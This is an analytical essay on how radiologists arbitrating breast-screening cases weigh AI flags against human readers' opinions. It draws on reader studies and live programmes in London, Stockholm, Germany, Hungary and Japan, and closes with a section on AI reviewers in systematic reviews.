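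The asymmetry between marks and missing marks could matter more, because at arbitration both effects would favour not recalling the woman. When only the AI has flagged her, the arbitrator may dismiss the mark, and a colleague has already cleared her. When only the colleague has flagged her, the arbitrator may be reassured that the AI marked nothing. This reassurance should be weaker than in the NHS readers' experiment, since a colleague's flag usually shows the arbitrator where to look.

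An arbitrator is right to be somewhat reassured when the AI clears a woman. In Nottingham, a woman whom the first human reader flagged had about a 23% chance of cancer before anyone consulted the AI. If the AI then cleared her, the chance fell to roughly 7%, as calculated earlier. An arbitrator with a 5% threshold should still recall her, but one who took the AI's all-clear to be about 1.4 times as reassuring as it really was would put her risk below 5% and not recall her.

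## A reader study of 8,732 arbitrations with the AI's marks visible

Most of these experiments asked people to weigh one outside opinion against their own. Warren and colleagues gave NHS readers the arbitrator's actual task, in which a human opinion and an AI opinion may conflict. They took the mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres, mostly from 2016, and put the cases through arbitration twice. In the human arm, the arbitrators saw the opinions of the two original readers. In the AI arm, the opinion of Google's system replaced the second reader's. The researchers excluded some women, mainly because the system could not process their images, and 45,602 remained. The human arm required 3,449 arbitrations and the AI arm 5,283, a total of 8,732.

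Within 39 months of the screen, 723 of the women were diagnosed with cancer. The original screen found 352 of these cancers, 136 were interval cancers, and the next round found the other 235 (next-round cancers).

### How the pairs worked

Eighteen radiologists and four consultant radiographers arbitrated in pairs, as they would at work. Each batch of ten cases mixed the two arms. The readers had 3 to 36 years of experience, but only one had used AI before. Their training included a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases that showed the AI's decision and the true outcome.

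For each case, the pair looked at the current images and any from the previous round before seeing the earlier opinions. In the AI arm, the human reader's paperwork and the AI's boxes appeared together. The pair scored each breast from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant recall, and drew a box around anything that justified recall. Their decisions did not affect anyone's care.

The pairs always knew which opinion came from the AI, because only the human opinions were on paper, copied out by research radiographers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the Strasbourg experiment, hid the source by showing every mark as an identical box. Doing that in London would have meant withholding the comments and sketches that NHS arbitrators normally use. Warren and colleagues accept that knowing the source may have biased the pairs, but point out that arbitrators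 would also know it in a real service, and that any bias might change as readers gained experience with AI.

The study therefore cannot compare disclosure with concealment. It can compare the two arms, but they differ in which women were flagged as well as in who flagged them.

### Seventy more cancers flagged, nine more recalled

After arbitration, the two arms performed almost equally. Sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, a difference of 1.2 percentage points (plausible range −0.7 to 3.2). Specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. The study met its main goal of showing that the AI arm was no more than five percentage points worse on either measure. The researchers estimated that total reading time would fall by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

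Before arbitration in London, at least one of the two readers in the AI arm had flagged 65.4% of the cancers, compared with 55.7% in the human arm, a relative difference of 17%. After arbitration, the AI arm had recalled 3% more cancers than the human arm. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study of the same system at five UK services, estimated that replacing a reader with the AI would raise cancer detection by 18–20%, but it could not model arbitrators' decisions.

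Most of the loss was among cancers that the original screen had missed. Sensitivity for interval cancers fell from 32.4% to 8.8% in the AI arm and from 15.4% to 5.9% in the human arm. For next-round cancers, it fell from 34.0% to 8.1% in the AI arm and from 12.8% to 5.5% in the human arm. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of women. The brackets show the share of flagged women whom the programme recalled.

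| | Human arm, flagged | Human arm, recalled | AI arm, flagged | AI arm, recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screen | 352 | 326 (93%) | 349 | 325 (93%) |
| Interval cancer | 21 | 8 (38%) | 44 | 12 (27%) |
| Next-round cancer | 30 | 13 (43%) | 80 | 19 (24%) |
| All cancers | 403 | 347 (86%) | 473 | 356 (75%) |
| No cancer | about 3,900 | about 1,570 (40%) | about 5,300 | about 1,440 (27%) |

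"Flagged" means that either reader raised a flag. Both arms therefore include the first human reader's flags, so the 75% and 27% are not survival rates for the AI's flags alone.

Arbitrators upheld a smaller share of flags in the AI arm, both among women with cancer and among women without it. This pattern would appear if arbitrators demanded more evidence for AI flags, because they would then dismiss more cancers as well as more false alarms. It would also appear if the AI flagged things that people find hard to see.

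The mix of cancers explains about seven of the 11 percentage points between the human arm's 86% and the AI arm's 75%. A cancer that neither original reader flagged could not count as found at the original screen, so every cancer that the AI alone brought to arbitration was an interval or next-round cancer. Interval and next-round cancers made up 26% of the flagged cancers in the AI arm and 13% in the human arm. If the pairs in the AI arm had recalled each group at the human arm's rates, 79% of the flagged cancers would have been recalled. The remaining four points come from the AI arm's lower recall of interval and next-round cancers, which could reflect bias.

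In the AI arm, the programme recalled 25% of the flagged women with interval or next-round cancers and 27% of the flagged women without cancer. These similar rates also suggest that arbitrators mostly saw nothing that set the women with cancer apart. If they had seen signs of these cancers but required strong evidence to recall, they should still have recalled a larger share of the women with cancer. On older film mammograms, only 16–27% of interval cancers showed an abnormality on the previous screening images, even when reviewers looked back for one, according to *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*.

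### The effect of the arbitration rule

Separating the two centres changes the picture considerably. Centre 1 in the table arbitrated only disagreements, and centre 2 arbitrated every flag.

| | Centre 1, human arm | Centre 1, AI arm | Centre 2, human arm | Centre 2, AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged women with cancer who were recalled | 88% | 77% | 84% | 74% |
| Flagged women without cancer who were recalled | 56% | 30% | 30% | 25% |
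| Final recall rate | 4.3% | 3.7% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| PPV | 17.0% | 20.7% | 19.1% | 19.1% |

At centre 1, the human arm kept many more false alarms than the AI arm, mainly because two flags there led straight to recall, so fewer of the human arm's false alarms reached an arbitrator. The published totals imply that about 750 women were recalled this way in the human arm and about 360 in the AI arm. Some of the extra agreement between humans may have been copying, since second readers there could see the first opinion. Among the cases that did reach arbitration, the pairs recalled about 26% in the human arm and 23% in the AI arm.

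At centre 2, where the pairs saw every flag, the two arms ended with the same PPV and almost the same recall rate. This gives little reason to think the pairs were much stricter in the AI arm overall. They may also have had a habitual sense of how many women to recall, which would bring the two recall rates closer regardless of what the readers had flagged.

At centre 2, the pairs still recalled a smaller share of the flagged women with interval or next-round cancers in the AI arm (15 of 63, 24%) than in the human arm (14 of 29, 48%). The 29 cancers in the human arm were probably easier for the arbitrators to recognise, because a human second reader can flag only what a human can see. The gap would also widen if the arbitrators discounted the AI's opinion, and the numbers are too small to separate the two explanations.

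### Flags from the AI and flags from the first reader

Several of the published figures can be combined to divide the AI arm by who raised the flag. The AI's column includes women whom the first reader also flagged.

| | Flagged by the AI | Recalled | Flagged only by the first reader | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screen | 332 | 319 (96%) | 17 | 6 (35%) |
| Interval or next-round cancer | 105 | 25 (24%) | 19 | 6 (32%) |
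| No cancer | 3,124 | 817 (26%) | about 2,170 | about 620 (29%) |

The pairs were reluctant to recall women when only the first reader had flagged a case. Of the 17 women with cancers that the original screen had found but the AI had not marked, they did not recall 11. The missing marks may have reassured them, as they seem to have reassured the NHS readers in the eye-tracking study. But cancers that the AI misses may also be unusually faint. The pairs in the human arm dismissed 26 cancers that the original service had recalled, and some of those may have been in the same women. Arbitration dismissed no more of these cancers in the AI arm than in the human arm, so any harm from missing marks was offset elsewhere.

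The survival rates for healthy women were similar, at 26% and 29%, but the AI's figure includes women whom both readers flagged, some of whom centre 1 recalled automatically. The rate for women flagged only by the AI must have been lower.

The difference is clearer among the dismissed flags. Of about 2,400 women whom the AI had flagged and the pairs sent home, 93 had cancer (3.9%). Of roughly 1,570 sent home after a flag from the first reader alone, 24 did (1.5%). A stricter threshold for the AI would raise the cancer rate among its dismissed flags, but so would cancers that arbitrators cannot see, and these averages are a poor guide to the women close to the threshold.

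An ideal arbitrator who saw nothing on the images would still treat the AI's flag as evidence, but on these figures it was often too weak to justify recall. The average risk of 3.9% was below the 5% threshold used in the earlier examples, and recall would not have found all 93 cancers. Recalling all 2,400 women would have raised the AI arm's recall rate from 3.9% to about 9.2%, with 25 healthy women recalled for each woman with cancer. Some of the 93 women with cancer probably had a much higher risk than the average, and a fair arbitrator should have recalled them.

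### The 93 dismissed cancers

The 93 cancers were 13 found at the original screen, 28 interval cancers and 52 next-round cancers. For 84 of them, specialists outside the study had marked where the cancer was or would later appear, so the researchers could check the AI's boxes against the true location.

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer, with no other boxes | 24 |
| The cancer, with other boxes elsewhere | 20 |
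| One of several cancers, but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong places | 36 |

In the last group, the arbitrators found nothing worrying inside the AI's box and sent the women home. These women had cancer, but the arbitrators may well have judged the box correctly. Greater trust in the AI would have led to recall, but further tests aimed at the wrong part of the breast could easily have missed the cancer. If the proportions were the same among the nine women without a recorded location, the AI had correctly marked a cancer in about 53 of the 93 women, or 2.2% of all the women whose AI flags the pairs dismissed.

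A mistaken dismissal is most likely among the 24 women with a single correct finding, because the AI had marked the right place and nothing else on the images would have distracted the arbitrator. Even so, the lesion may have looked harmless.

Warren and colleagues suggest that extra boxes distracted the arbitrators in other cases. Women whose cancers the arbitrators dismissed had an average of 1.27 false boxes, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Part of that difference would arise without any distraction, because a flag that misses the cancer consists entirely of false boxes, while many of the other women with cancer had no boxes at all. Distraction could explain why the arbitrators dismissed the 20 women who had a correct box and others elsewhere, and perhaps the four with several cancers, but not the other 60.

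Earlier images probably played a larger part. They were available for 75.3% of the 93 women, compared with 50.5% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. Where they were available, the pairs reported that the images had changed the decision in 65.7% of the dismissed cancers and 60.0% of all cases. (The paper's discussion gives 71% instead of 65.7%.) A pair who saw no change since the last screen had a sensible reason to overrule the AI, which had not used the earlier images, but some slow-growing cancers may show no visible change between screens.

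The comparison with all arbitrated cases is not ideal, because women at their first screen have no earlier images and readers flag them much more often. In the companion study, the first reader flagged 11.8% of first screens but 5.5% of screens overall. First screens therefore add many healthy women to arbitration and lower the share with earlier images. Comparing the 93 with the flagged cancers that the pairs did recall would better show whether earlier images misled the pairs.

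The same problem affects the readers' ratings of the AI. The pairs were somewhat or very dissatisfied with its assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all AI-arm arbitrations. But they had overruled the AI in all 93, whereas the wider group includes many cases where they agreed with it. The 87% mostly confirms that they dismissed these flags because they disagreed with them, rather than by oversight. Their ratings for the 2,307 false alarms they correctly dismissed would be more informative. If those ratings were about the same, the pairs could not tell the AI's good flags from its bad ones.

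Those 2,307 were 74% of the 3,124 healthy women the AI had flagged. Across the two arms, 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrations involved healthy women, so arbitrators who dismissed most cases would usually have been right.

### What the readers thought of the AI

Twenty-one of the 22 readers completed a survey after the study. Fifteen said they "somewhat trusted" the AI's information, the second-lowest of five options. Four trusted it moderately, one very much and one not at all. Nobody chose the highest option. The survey results include no matching question about colleagues, so it is unclear whether the readers trusted the AI less than they would trust another person.

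Asked about the AI's weaknesses, 12 of the 21 readers said it flagged too many calcifications, and 12 said it was unreliable in cases with earlier images. Six gave both answers, so 18 gave at least one. These were general impressions, not explanations of particular decisions. The complaint about earlier images was accurate, and the AI in Strasbourg, from a different company, also flagged many harmless calcifications. A reader may therefore reasonably give less weight to an AI flag on a calcification, as long as the adjustment is no larger than the AI's record justifies.

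The AI may also have been weaker on images from Siemens machines, and the readers may have found this weakness harder to notice. Among 35 women with cancer whose images came from those machines, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower in the AI arm than in the human arm (plausible range from 14.3 points lower to no difference). Fewer than 1% of the examinations used to train the system came from Siemens machines. If the difference is real, an arbitrator should give the AI's opinion less weight on those images.

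Google's accounts of the study differ in their emphasis on trust. *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* (Matias and Shetty, 2026) describes the overruled cancers as a reason to build specialists' trust in the AI's ability to catch subtle cancers. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) also mentions trust, but adds that most of the 93 were hard to spot and that the AI needs to explain its results better. The second account fits the evidence better. More trust alone would have let through false alarms as well as cancers, whereas an explanation might have helped the pairs tell them apart. *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* (O'Hare) reports that the radiologist Fiona Gilbert, a co-author of the study, expects the arbitration results to inform EDITH, a large UK trial of AI in breast screening.

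### An earlier study in Japan

Warren and colleagues cite one previous study in which real readers arbitrated between a human and an AI, *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for screening mammography* (Nakai and colleagues, 2024). It used mammograms from 278 women at a Japanese centre, 90 of whom had cancer. Nakai and colleagues used Japanese images to adjust an AI system developed on American and British data. Ten readers worked in five pairs, each with one junior and one senior reader.

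*AI Dual Read Breast Cancer Screening*, a summary on HealthManagement.org, describes the procedure. Each reader first assessed the cases alone. At least three months later, the senior readers read them again with the junior's opinion visible, which represented routine double reading. The seniors also arbitrated when the AI and the junior disagreed, which happened in only 29% of cases, and they saw both opinions before deciding.

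Compared with routine double reading, the AI version raised sensitivity by 7.6 percentage points and lowered specificity by 3.4. The gain in sensitivity remained after arbitration, unlike most of the gain in London. One likely reason is that the Japanese study counted only cancers confirmed within 12 months of screening, which should be easier to see than cancers found up to three years later. A third of the women in the study set had cancer, which also gave the readers more reason to take a flag seriously. Warren and colleagues consider the study a poor guide to NHS practice because of this mix of cases, the use of ultrasound and the different form of arbitration.

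The seniors sided with the junior reader in 63% of arbitrations and with the AI in 37%. The AI was about as sensitive as four of the five juniors and more specific, so the seniors seem to have discounted its opinions. When two readers disagree on a yes-or-no question, the one that is more accurate overall is right in more than half of the disagreements. An arbitrator who had only the two opinions to go on should therefore usually have chosen the AI.

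The seniors could also see the images, however, and their choices did little harm overall. Always siding with the AI would have made the final decisions identical to the AI's. The seniors' actual results were close to that, and the AI clearly outperformed only one of the five pairs. Siding with the junior led to more missed cancers, and siding with the AI led to slightly more false alarms. The seniors had also already decided each of these cases with only the junior's opinion in view, which may have made them less willing to change sides when they saw the AI's.

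## What happened to AI flags in live screening programmes

The arbitrators in London and Japan were rereading old mammograms, so their decisions did not affect anyone's care. Several live screening programmes have published what happened to their AI's flags. None of them randomly hid which opinions came from the AI, so their results cannot isolate the effect of knowing the source, but they do show how often arbitrators recalled women the AI had flagged and how many cancers those recalls found.

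### Five combinations of flags in Stockholm

In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in Stockholm, a panel of two radiologists discussed every case that either human reader or the AI had flagged. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025) sorted the flagged cases among 54,991 women by which reader, human or AI, had flagged them.

| Who flagged the case | Cases | Recalled | Cancers | Cancers per recall (PPV) | Cancers per flagged case |
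|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| AI | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22.1% | 1.0% |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% | 9.7% |
| AI and two radiologists | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% | 28.3% |

When only one reader had flagged a case, the panel was three times as likely to recall the woman if that reader was a radiologist rather than the AI. Yet the AI's flags led to 19 cancer diagnoses and the radiologists' flags to nine, from almost the same number of cases. The last column counts only cancers that the hospital confirmed after a recall. Panels did not recall 1,800 of the 1,886 women whom only the AI had flagged, so the 1.0% excludes any cancers among them.

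The two rows with two flags are more revealing because at least one radiologist had seen something suspicious in each case. Panels recalled 57% of the women when both flags came from radiologists and 39% when one came from the AI, even though the second group had nearly seven times as many confirmed cancers per case. Comparing the rows also shows how much one extra flag changed the odds of recall and of a confirmed cancer.

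| Extra flag | Who else had flagged the case | Odds of recall | Odds of confirmed cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | One radiologist | × 3.8 | × 22 |
| AI | Two radiologists | × 3.6 | × 27 |
| Second radiologist | One radiologist | × 8.1 | × 3.0 |
| Second radiologist | AI and one radiologist | × 7.6 | × 3.7 |

An extra flag from the AI was much better evidence of cancer than an extra flag from a radiologist, but the panels followed the radiologist's flag more closely. They seem to have given the AI's flags too little weight.

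Panels also seem to have given too little weight to the AI's all-clears. They recalled 623 women whom the AI had not flagged, and 18 of them had cancer. Those 623 women made up 46% of all recalls and 8% of the cancers. The low PPVs here are stronger evidence than the high ones, because a fair arbitrator could also produce high PPVs, as in the earlier invented example. If the average risk among recalled women was 2.5%, some of them must have had a risk of 2.5% or less.

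Recalling the 623 women meant about 34 unnecessary recalls for each cancer, which a panel might reasonably accept. But then it should also have been willing to recall women at a similar risk when the AI had flagged them.

The 2025 analysis covers 590 fewer women than the original trial. Radiologists had flagged about 500 of those women, and 34 had cancer. These women may have reported a lump at their appointment, since Swedish programmes count cancers found that way as screen-detected. If so, leaving them out makes the comparison fairer, because a panel would have recalled many of them for the lump whatever the readers thought of their images.

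### What the panels knew

The panels saw the AI's score even for cases it had not flagged, as Dembrower and colleagues noted in their original paper. When a radiologist had flagged a case and the AI had not, the panel could therefore see that the AI's score was below the 53.4 needed for a flag. The panel also knew what the two radiologists had decided.

The panel might even include one of the radiologists who had first read the case. If its members had been chosen at random from the hospital's 11 breast radiologists, a radiologist who raised a lone flag would have been on the panel 18% of the time. When only the AI had flagged a case, there would have been a 35% chance that the panel included someone who had already cleared the woman. So a lone AI flag differed from a lone radiologist's flag in more than its source, because two radiologists had disagreed with it instead of one, and one of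 them could well be on the panel.

Dembrower and colleagues suggested in 2023 that knowing about the two all-clears made panels more inclined to send the woman home. That would not be a bias against AI, since panels would have resisted a lone flag from a third radiologist in the same way. In 2025, AuntMinnie quoted them as saying that the results suggest "differential reliance" on an opinion depending on whether it came from the AI or a fellow radiologist. They also acknowledged that the panels might not have mistrusted the AI, because the mammograms it flagged might contain signs less obvious to a radiologist.

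An accompanying editorial by the Duke University radiologist Lars Grimm took a firmer view, at least in its title. *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines* (Grimm, 2025) assumes that the panels mistrusted the AI and were wrong to do so. The passages AuntMinnie quotes are more cautious. In them, Grimm wrote that longer follow-up would assess the false negatives, and that understanding AI's influence on radiologists would take more work in other settings.

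The explanation about less obvious signs is hard to dismiss. The panel members were colleagues of the first two readers and had similar training, so they would probably have agreed with other radiologists more often than with the AI even if they had not seen any earlier opinions. That could explain much of the gap between the eightfold and fourfold increases in the odds of recall. If so, the panels were still making too little use of the AI, but hiding the source of its flags would not have helped.

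In all 19 cancers that only the AI had flagged, its mark was in the right place, so the panel knew where to look. However, these were all cancers in women whom the panels recalled, and a panel is more likely to recall a woman when the mark surrounds something suspicious. In London, many of the AI-flagged cancers that arbitrators dismissed had marks only in the wrong places.

Following up the women whom the panels sent home would help settle the question. Dembrower and colleagues planned to check after 23 months for interval cancers among women whom a reader had flagged and the panel had dismissed. The trial can compare dismissed flags by source, although it cannot compare interval cancer rates between reading strategies because every woman had all three readings. Panels sent home 388 women whom the AI and one radiologist had both flagged. If ten or more of them had cancer, that group's average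 risk would have been higher than that of the women recalled on two radiologists' flags, which would not happen if the panels judged risk accurately and used one threshold. The equivalent number for the 1,800 women flagged only by the AI is about 45. Both counts would need some adjustment for cancers that became visible only after the screen.

AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* reported that the interval cancer results were due by June 2025. They do not seem to have appeared by December 2026.

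### A German study in which some readers did not see the AI's opinion

A much larger study, PRAIM, offers a way to check whether panels would show the same pattern without seeing the AI's opinion. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The AI came from Vara, whose staff were among the paper's authors. It analysed every examination, but only radiologists who chose to use Vara's viewing software saw the results. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers used that software, and the other 201,079 women were the control group.

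The AI tagged 57% of all examinations as normal. If either radiologist flagged a case anyway, it went to a consensus discussion between both readers and a head radiologist. The published totals allow a comparison of cases with and without a normal tag in each group.

| | AI group, tagged normal | AI group, not tagged normal | Control group, tagged normal | Control group, not tagged normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
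| Sent to consensus | 8,032 | 24,309 | 5,454 | 16,542 |
| Recalled | 1,905 (24%) | 9,698 (40%) | 1,162 (21%) | 6,565 (40%) |
| Cancers | 20 | 1,659 | 25 | 1,177 |
| Cancers per consensus case | 0.2% | 6.8% | 0.5% | 7.1% |

The results in the AI group resemble those from Stockholm. Panels recalled cases tagged normal less often than other cases, but the difference in recall was far smaller than the difference in risk. They recalled 1,905 women whose cases the AI had tagged normal and found 20 cancers, about one for every 95 women recalled.

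The control group had nearly the same recall rates, although neither reader had used the AI's software to report the case. Panels therefore seem to have recalled fewer normal-tagged cases because the images looked less suspicious, whether or not anyone saw the tag. This supports the idea that what radiologists could see on the images explains part of the Stockholm pattern. It also suggests that displaying the AI's all-clear did little to prevent unnecessary recalls, though Eisemann and colleagues had thought the tag might reduce them by exploiting automation bias.

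The tag may have affected the first readings more than the consensus discussions. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those for which the AI had no confident opinion. If they had found cancers among the normal-tagged examinations at the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group instead of 20. Some readers may have been too easily reassured, as the NHS readers in the eye-tracking study seem to have been.

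Another possible reason is that the radiologists decided which group each case belonged to through their choice of software. Some looked at the tags in their worklist, read the normal-tagged cases with the AI's software and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched partly because consensus discussions were easier when all the readers had marked the images in the same program. A radiologist who noticed something suspicious on a normal-tagged mammogram might also have switched, which would have moved any cancer there into the control group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this selection in their main results, which showed 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, at similar recall rates. The counts in the table are uncorrected. The comparison is also diluted, because in 59% of the AI group only one of the two readers used the AI's software.

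PRAIM handled the AI's flags differently from Stockholm. For the most suspicious 1.5% of examinations, the software showed an alert only if the radiologist had already cleared the woman. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. Radiologists saw alerts for 2,233 examinations and accepted 1,077 (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

In Germany, 24% of the alerts ended in a recall, compared with 4.6% of the lone AI flags in Stockholm. This does not show that the German radiologists trusted their AI more, because they also had good reason to take each alert seriously. Alerts appeared in only 0.9% of examinations, compared with 3.4% for lone AI flags in Stockholm, and 9% of the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, so radiologists saw few alerts and often found cancer after accepting one.

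An alert also differs from arbitration because the reader it contradicts is the one who judges it. That radiologist may be reluctant to admit a mistake, but can correct one without overruling a colleague. If the radiologist accepts the alert, the finding goes to the consensus discussion as a radiologist's flag, and someone in the room can defend it. Panels recalled half of the women in these cases, compared with 36% of all the women they discussed in the AI group. The panels may or may not have known that an alert had prompted the flag. Stronger evidence probably also contributed to the higher recall rate, since both a radiologist and an AI with a strict operating point suspected cancer.

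Nobody yet knows whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues planned to check after two to three years of follow-up.

### Cases that only the AI flagged

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) evaluated an AI as a safety check after ordinary double reading at four sites in Hungary. If the decision was not to recall a woman but the AI had flagged her, an additional arbitrator reviewed her images, which showed the regions the AI had marked as suspicious. Some of the paper's authors worked for Kheiron, the AI's developer.

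This arbitrator saw only AI flags, so their source could not be hidden, and there were no human flags for comparing the arbitrator's decisions. Every AI flag also challenged a decision that had already been completed, which is not the case in ordinary arbitration.

In the first pilot, one senior radiologist arbitrated and recalled six of 396 women, all of whom had cancer. This suggests a very strict threshold, since only 19% of the women recalled by ordinary double reading at the same site had cancer. An extended pilot, which included the first pilot's cases, used three arbitrators, who recalled 22 of 1,024 women and found 13 cancers. After the service went live in July 2022, the arbitrators recalled 48 of 1,186 women and found 11 cancers.

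During the pilots, the arbitrators had a practical reason to set a higher threshold for recall, whoever had flagged the case. The clinic had already told the women that the double reading was clear, and recalling a woman who has just received good news probably causes more distress. In live use, the clinic waited for the extra review before telling anyone the result. It also chose a stricter operating point, so the AI flagged 7.4% of cases instead of 11.2%. These changes make it hard to tell whether the arbitrators had come to trust the AI more.

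Ng and colleagues also worked out which flags would have remained at an even stricter operating point. In the extended pilot and live use combined, there would have been 731, which had led to 38 recalls and 21 cancer diagnoses. The other 1,479 flags, with lower scores, had led to 32 recalls and three cancer diagnoses. The higher-scoring flags were 14 times as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis, but only about 2.4 times as likely to lead to a recall. The paper describes arbitrators seeing marked regions but does not mention scores, so they may not have known which flags scored higher.

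Readers can compare the numbers with those from other services, including Aberdeen's, where someone reviewed flags that only the AI had raised.

| Programme | AI flags reviewed | Recalled | Cancers | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm trial | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 1.0 |
| Hungary, extended pilot | 1,024 | 22 (2.1%) | 13 | 1.3 |
| Hungary, live use | 1,186 | 48 (4.0%) | 11 | 0.9 |
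| Aberdeen | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 0.8 |
| German third-reader study | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 | 1.2 |

The German panels recalled about four times as large a share of these women as the Stockholm panels did, but found only slightly more cancers per flag. If the Stockholm panels had been dismissing many cancers that further tests could detect, the German panels might have been expected to find many more per flag. The comparison is loose because the AI systems, operating points and populations differed, and each row contains only 10 to 19 cancers. Still, it counts against the view that recalling more of the women flagged by an AI would uncover many missed cancers.

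The earlier test of whether panels used a stricter threshold for the AI was inconclusive, but the German study allows a fairer one. Subtracting the cases the AI also flagged from the radiologists' totals in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* leaves 1,041 cases flagged only by one or both radiologists. Panels recalled 414 of these women (40%) and found 13 cancers.

Panels recalled 40% of the women flagged only by radiologists, with a PPV of 3%, and 17% of those flagged only by the AI, with a PPV of 7%. The confirmed cancer rate was therefore about 1.2% in both groups. As in Stockholm, the AI's flags had the lower recall rate and the higher PPV. If the assumption behind Gaebler and Goel's test holds, this suggests that panels applied a stricter threshold to the AI's flags. However, the radiologists' group includes cases that both radiologists had flagged, which panels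 had more reason to recall.

The study acknowledges that seeing the AI's score may have biased the panels. It also notes that the radiologists learned the AI's results at every consensus discussion, which could have influenced how they read later cases. They first read each case without seeing the AI's opinion on it, but they could still draw on what earlier cases had taught them about what it tended to flag.

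### After an AI replaced one of the radiologists

In all the services in that table, at least two radiologists had read the mammogram before anyone reviewed the AI's flag. In ordinary arbitration between a human and an AI, only one radiologist has read the mammogram beforehand. The Stockholm hospital has worked that way since June 2023, when it replaced one of its two readers with the AI.

The hospital compared July 2018 to March 2019 with July 2023 to March 2024 (Imaging Technology News, 2024). From the first period to the second, the share of examinations that a reader flagged rose from 7.4% to 8.7%, while the recall rate fell from 2.8% to 2.5%. Panels therefore recalled about 38% of flagged women before the change and about 29% afterwards.

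The trial had predicted this quite well. If the hospital had used two radiologists without the AI during ScreenTrustCAD, panels would have recalled 1,629 of 4,104 flagged women (40%) and found 250 cancers. With the first radiologist and the AI, they would have recalled 1,556 of 4,972 (31%) and found 261. Replacing a radiologist with the AI would have led to fewer recalls and more cancers found, even if the panels gave the AI's flags too little weight.

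But those predictions reuse decisions by panels that also knew the second radiologist's opinion. In routine use there is no second radiologist, so a panel dismissing a lone AI flag has one colleague's all-clear instead of two. If the second all-clear had been a major reason for dismissing AI flags in the trial, panels should have become more willing to recall once it was gone. The overall share recalled shows no sign of this, but it could hide a change because the figures do not separate the AI's flags from the radiologist's. The hospital's staff, equipment and patients may also have changed in the five years between the two periods.

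The reported rise in cancer detection is less certain. AuntMinnie reports 4.8 cancers per 1,000 women before the change and 5.5 after it. But the counts in the same article, 93 cancers in 16,217 women and 154 in 26,629, give rates of 5.7 and 5.8 per 1,000.

Later figures from the hospital suggest a larger fall in recalls. In *One AI, one radiologist*, Nicholls reports from a September 2025 conference that the recall rate had dropped by 26% and cancer detection had risen by 12.2%. Dembrower told the conference that colleagues had been sceptical at first. As panels gained experience, they may have become more willing to accept the AI's all-clears, or stricter about every flag. Telling these explanations apart would require recall rates for each combination of flags, like those from the trial.

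Interval cancers would show what the panels missed, but the best results so far come from a trial that used AI differently. MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial, used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and to mark suspicious areas for them. Lund University reported 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it. These results are reassuring about AI-supported screening in general, but they tell us little about arbitration, because the radiologists saw the AI's marks before forming their opinions and the AI was not a separate reader they could overrule.

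The British trial EDITH has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). With that many women, researchers could compare the cancers that appear after dismissed AI flags and after dismissed human flags, if the trial records whether AI or a human raised each flag and what the arbitrator decided.

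## Third reviewers in research where an AI is one of two reviewers

Breast screening programmes can eventually check some of an arbitrator's decisions, because missed cancers tend to surface, but researchers who review scientific literature seldom can. In a systematic review, a team searches for every study on a question, and two reviewers independently decide from each title and abstract whether the study might qualify. The team then reads the remaining studies in full, extracts their data and rates each one's risk of bias (how far its methods could have distorted its results). An AI can replace one of the two reviewers at any of these steps, with another person as arbitrator.

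Many teams also use the arbitrator's verdicts to measure the AI's accuracy. If the arbitrator discounts the AI's opinions, the review will contain wrong decisions and the AI will seem less accurate than it is.

### How close calls distort an accuracy score

Suppose a human and an AI disagree on 100 of 1,000 records, and each is right on 50 of the 100. Sixty of the disagreements are clear, and the arbitrator decides them correctly, 30 for each side. The other 40 are too close to call, and the arbitrator sides with the human on all of them, although the AI is right on 20.

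| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which this side is right | 50 | 50 |
| Clear cases the arbitrator awards | 30 | 30 |
| Close cases the arbitrator awards | 40 | 0 |
| Apparent successes | 70 | 30 |
| True accuracy over 1,000 records | 95% | 95% |
| Measured accuracy over 1,000 records | 97% | 93% |

The last two rows assume that both reviewers were right whenever they agreed. Each reviewer actually made 50 mistakes, but the AI appears to have made 70 and the human 30. The arbitrator never overruled the AI when it was clearly right, so checking the clear cases would not reveal a bias. The published result would look the same if the arbitrator were fair and the human had been right in 70 of the disagreements.

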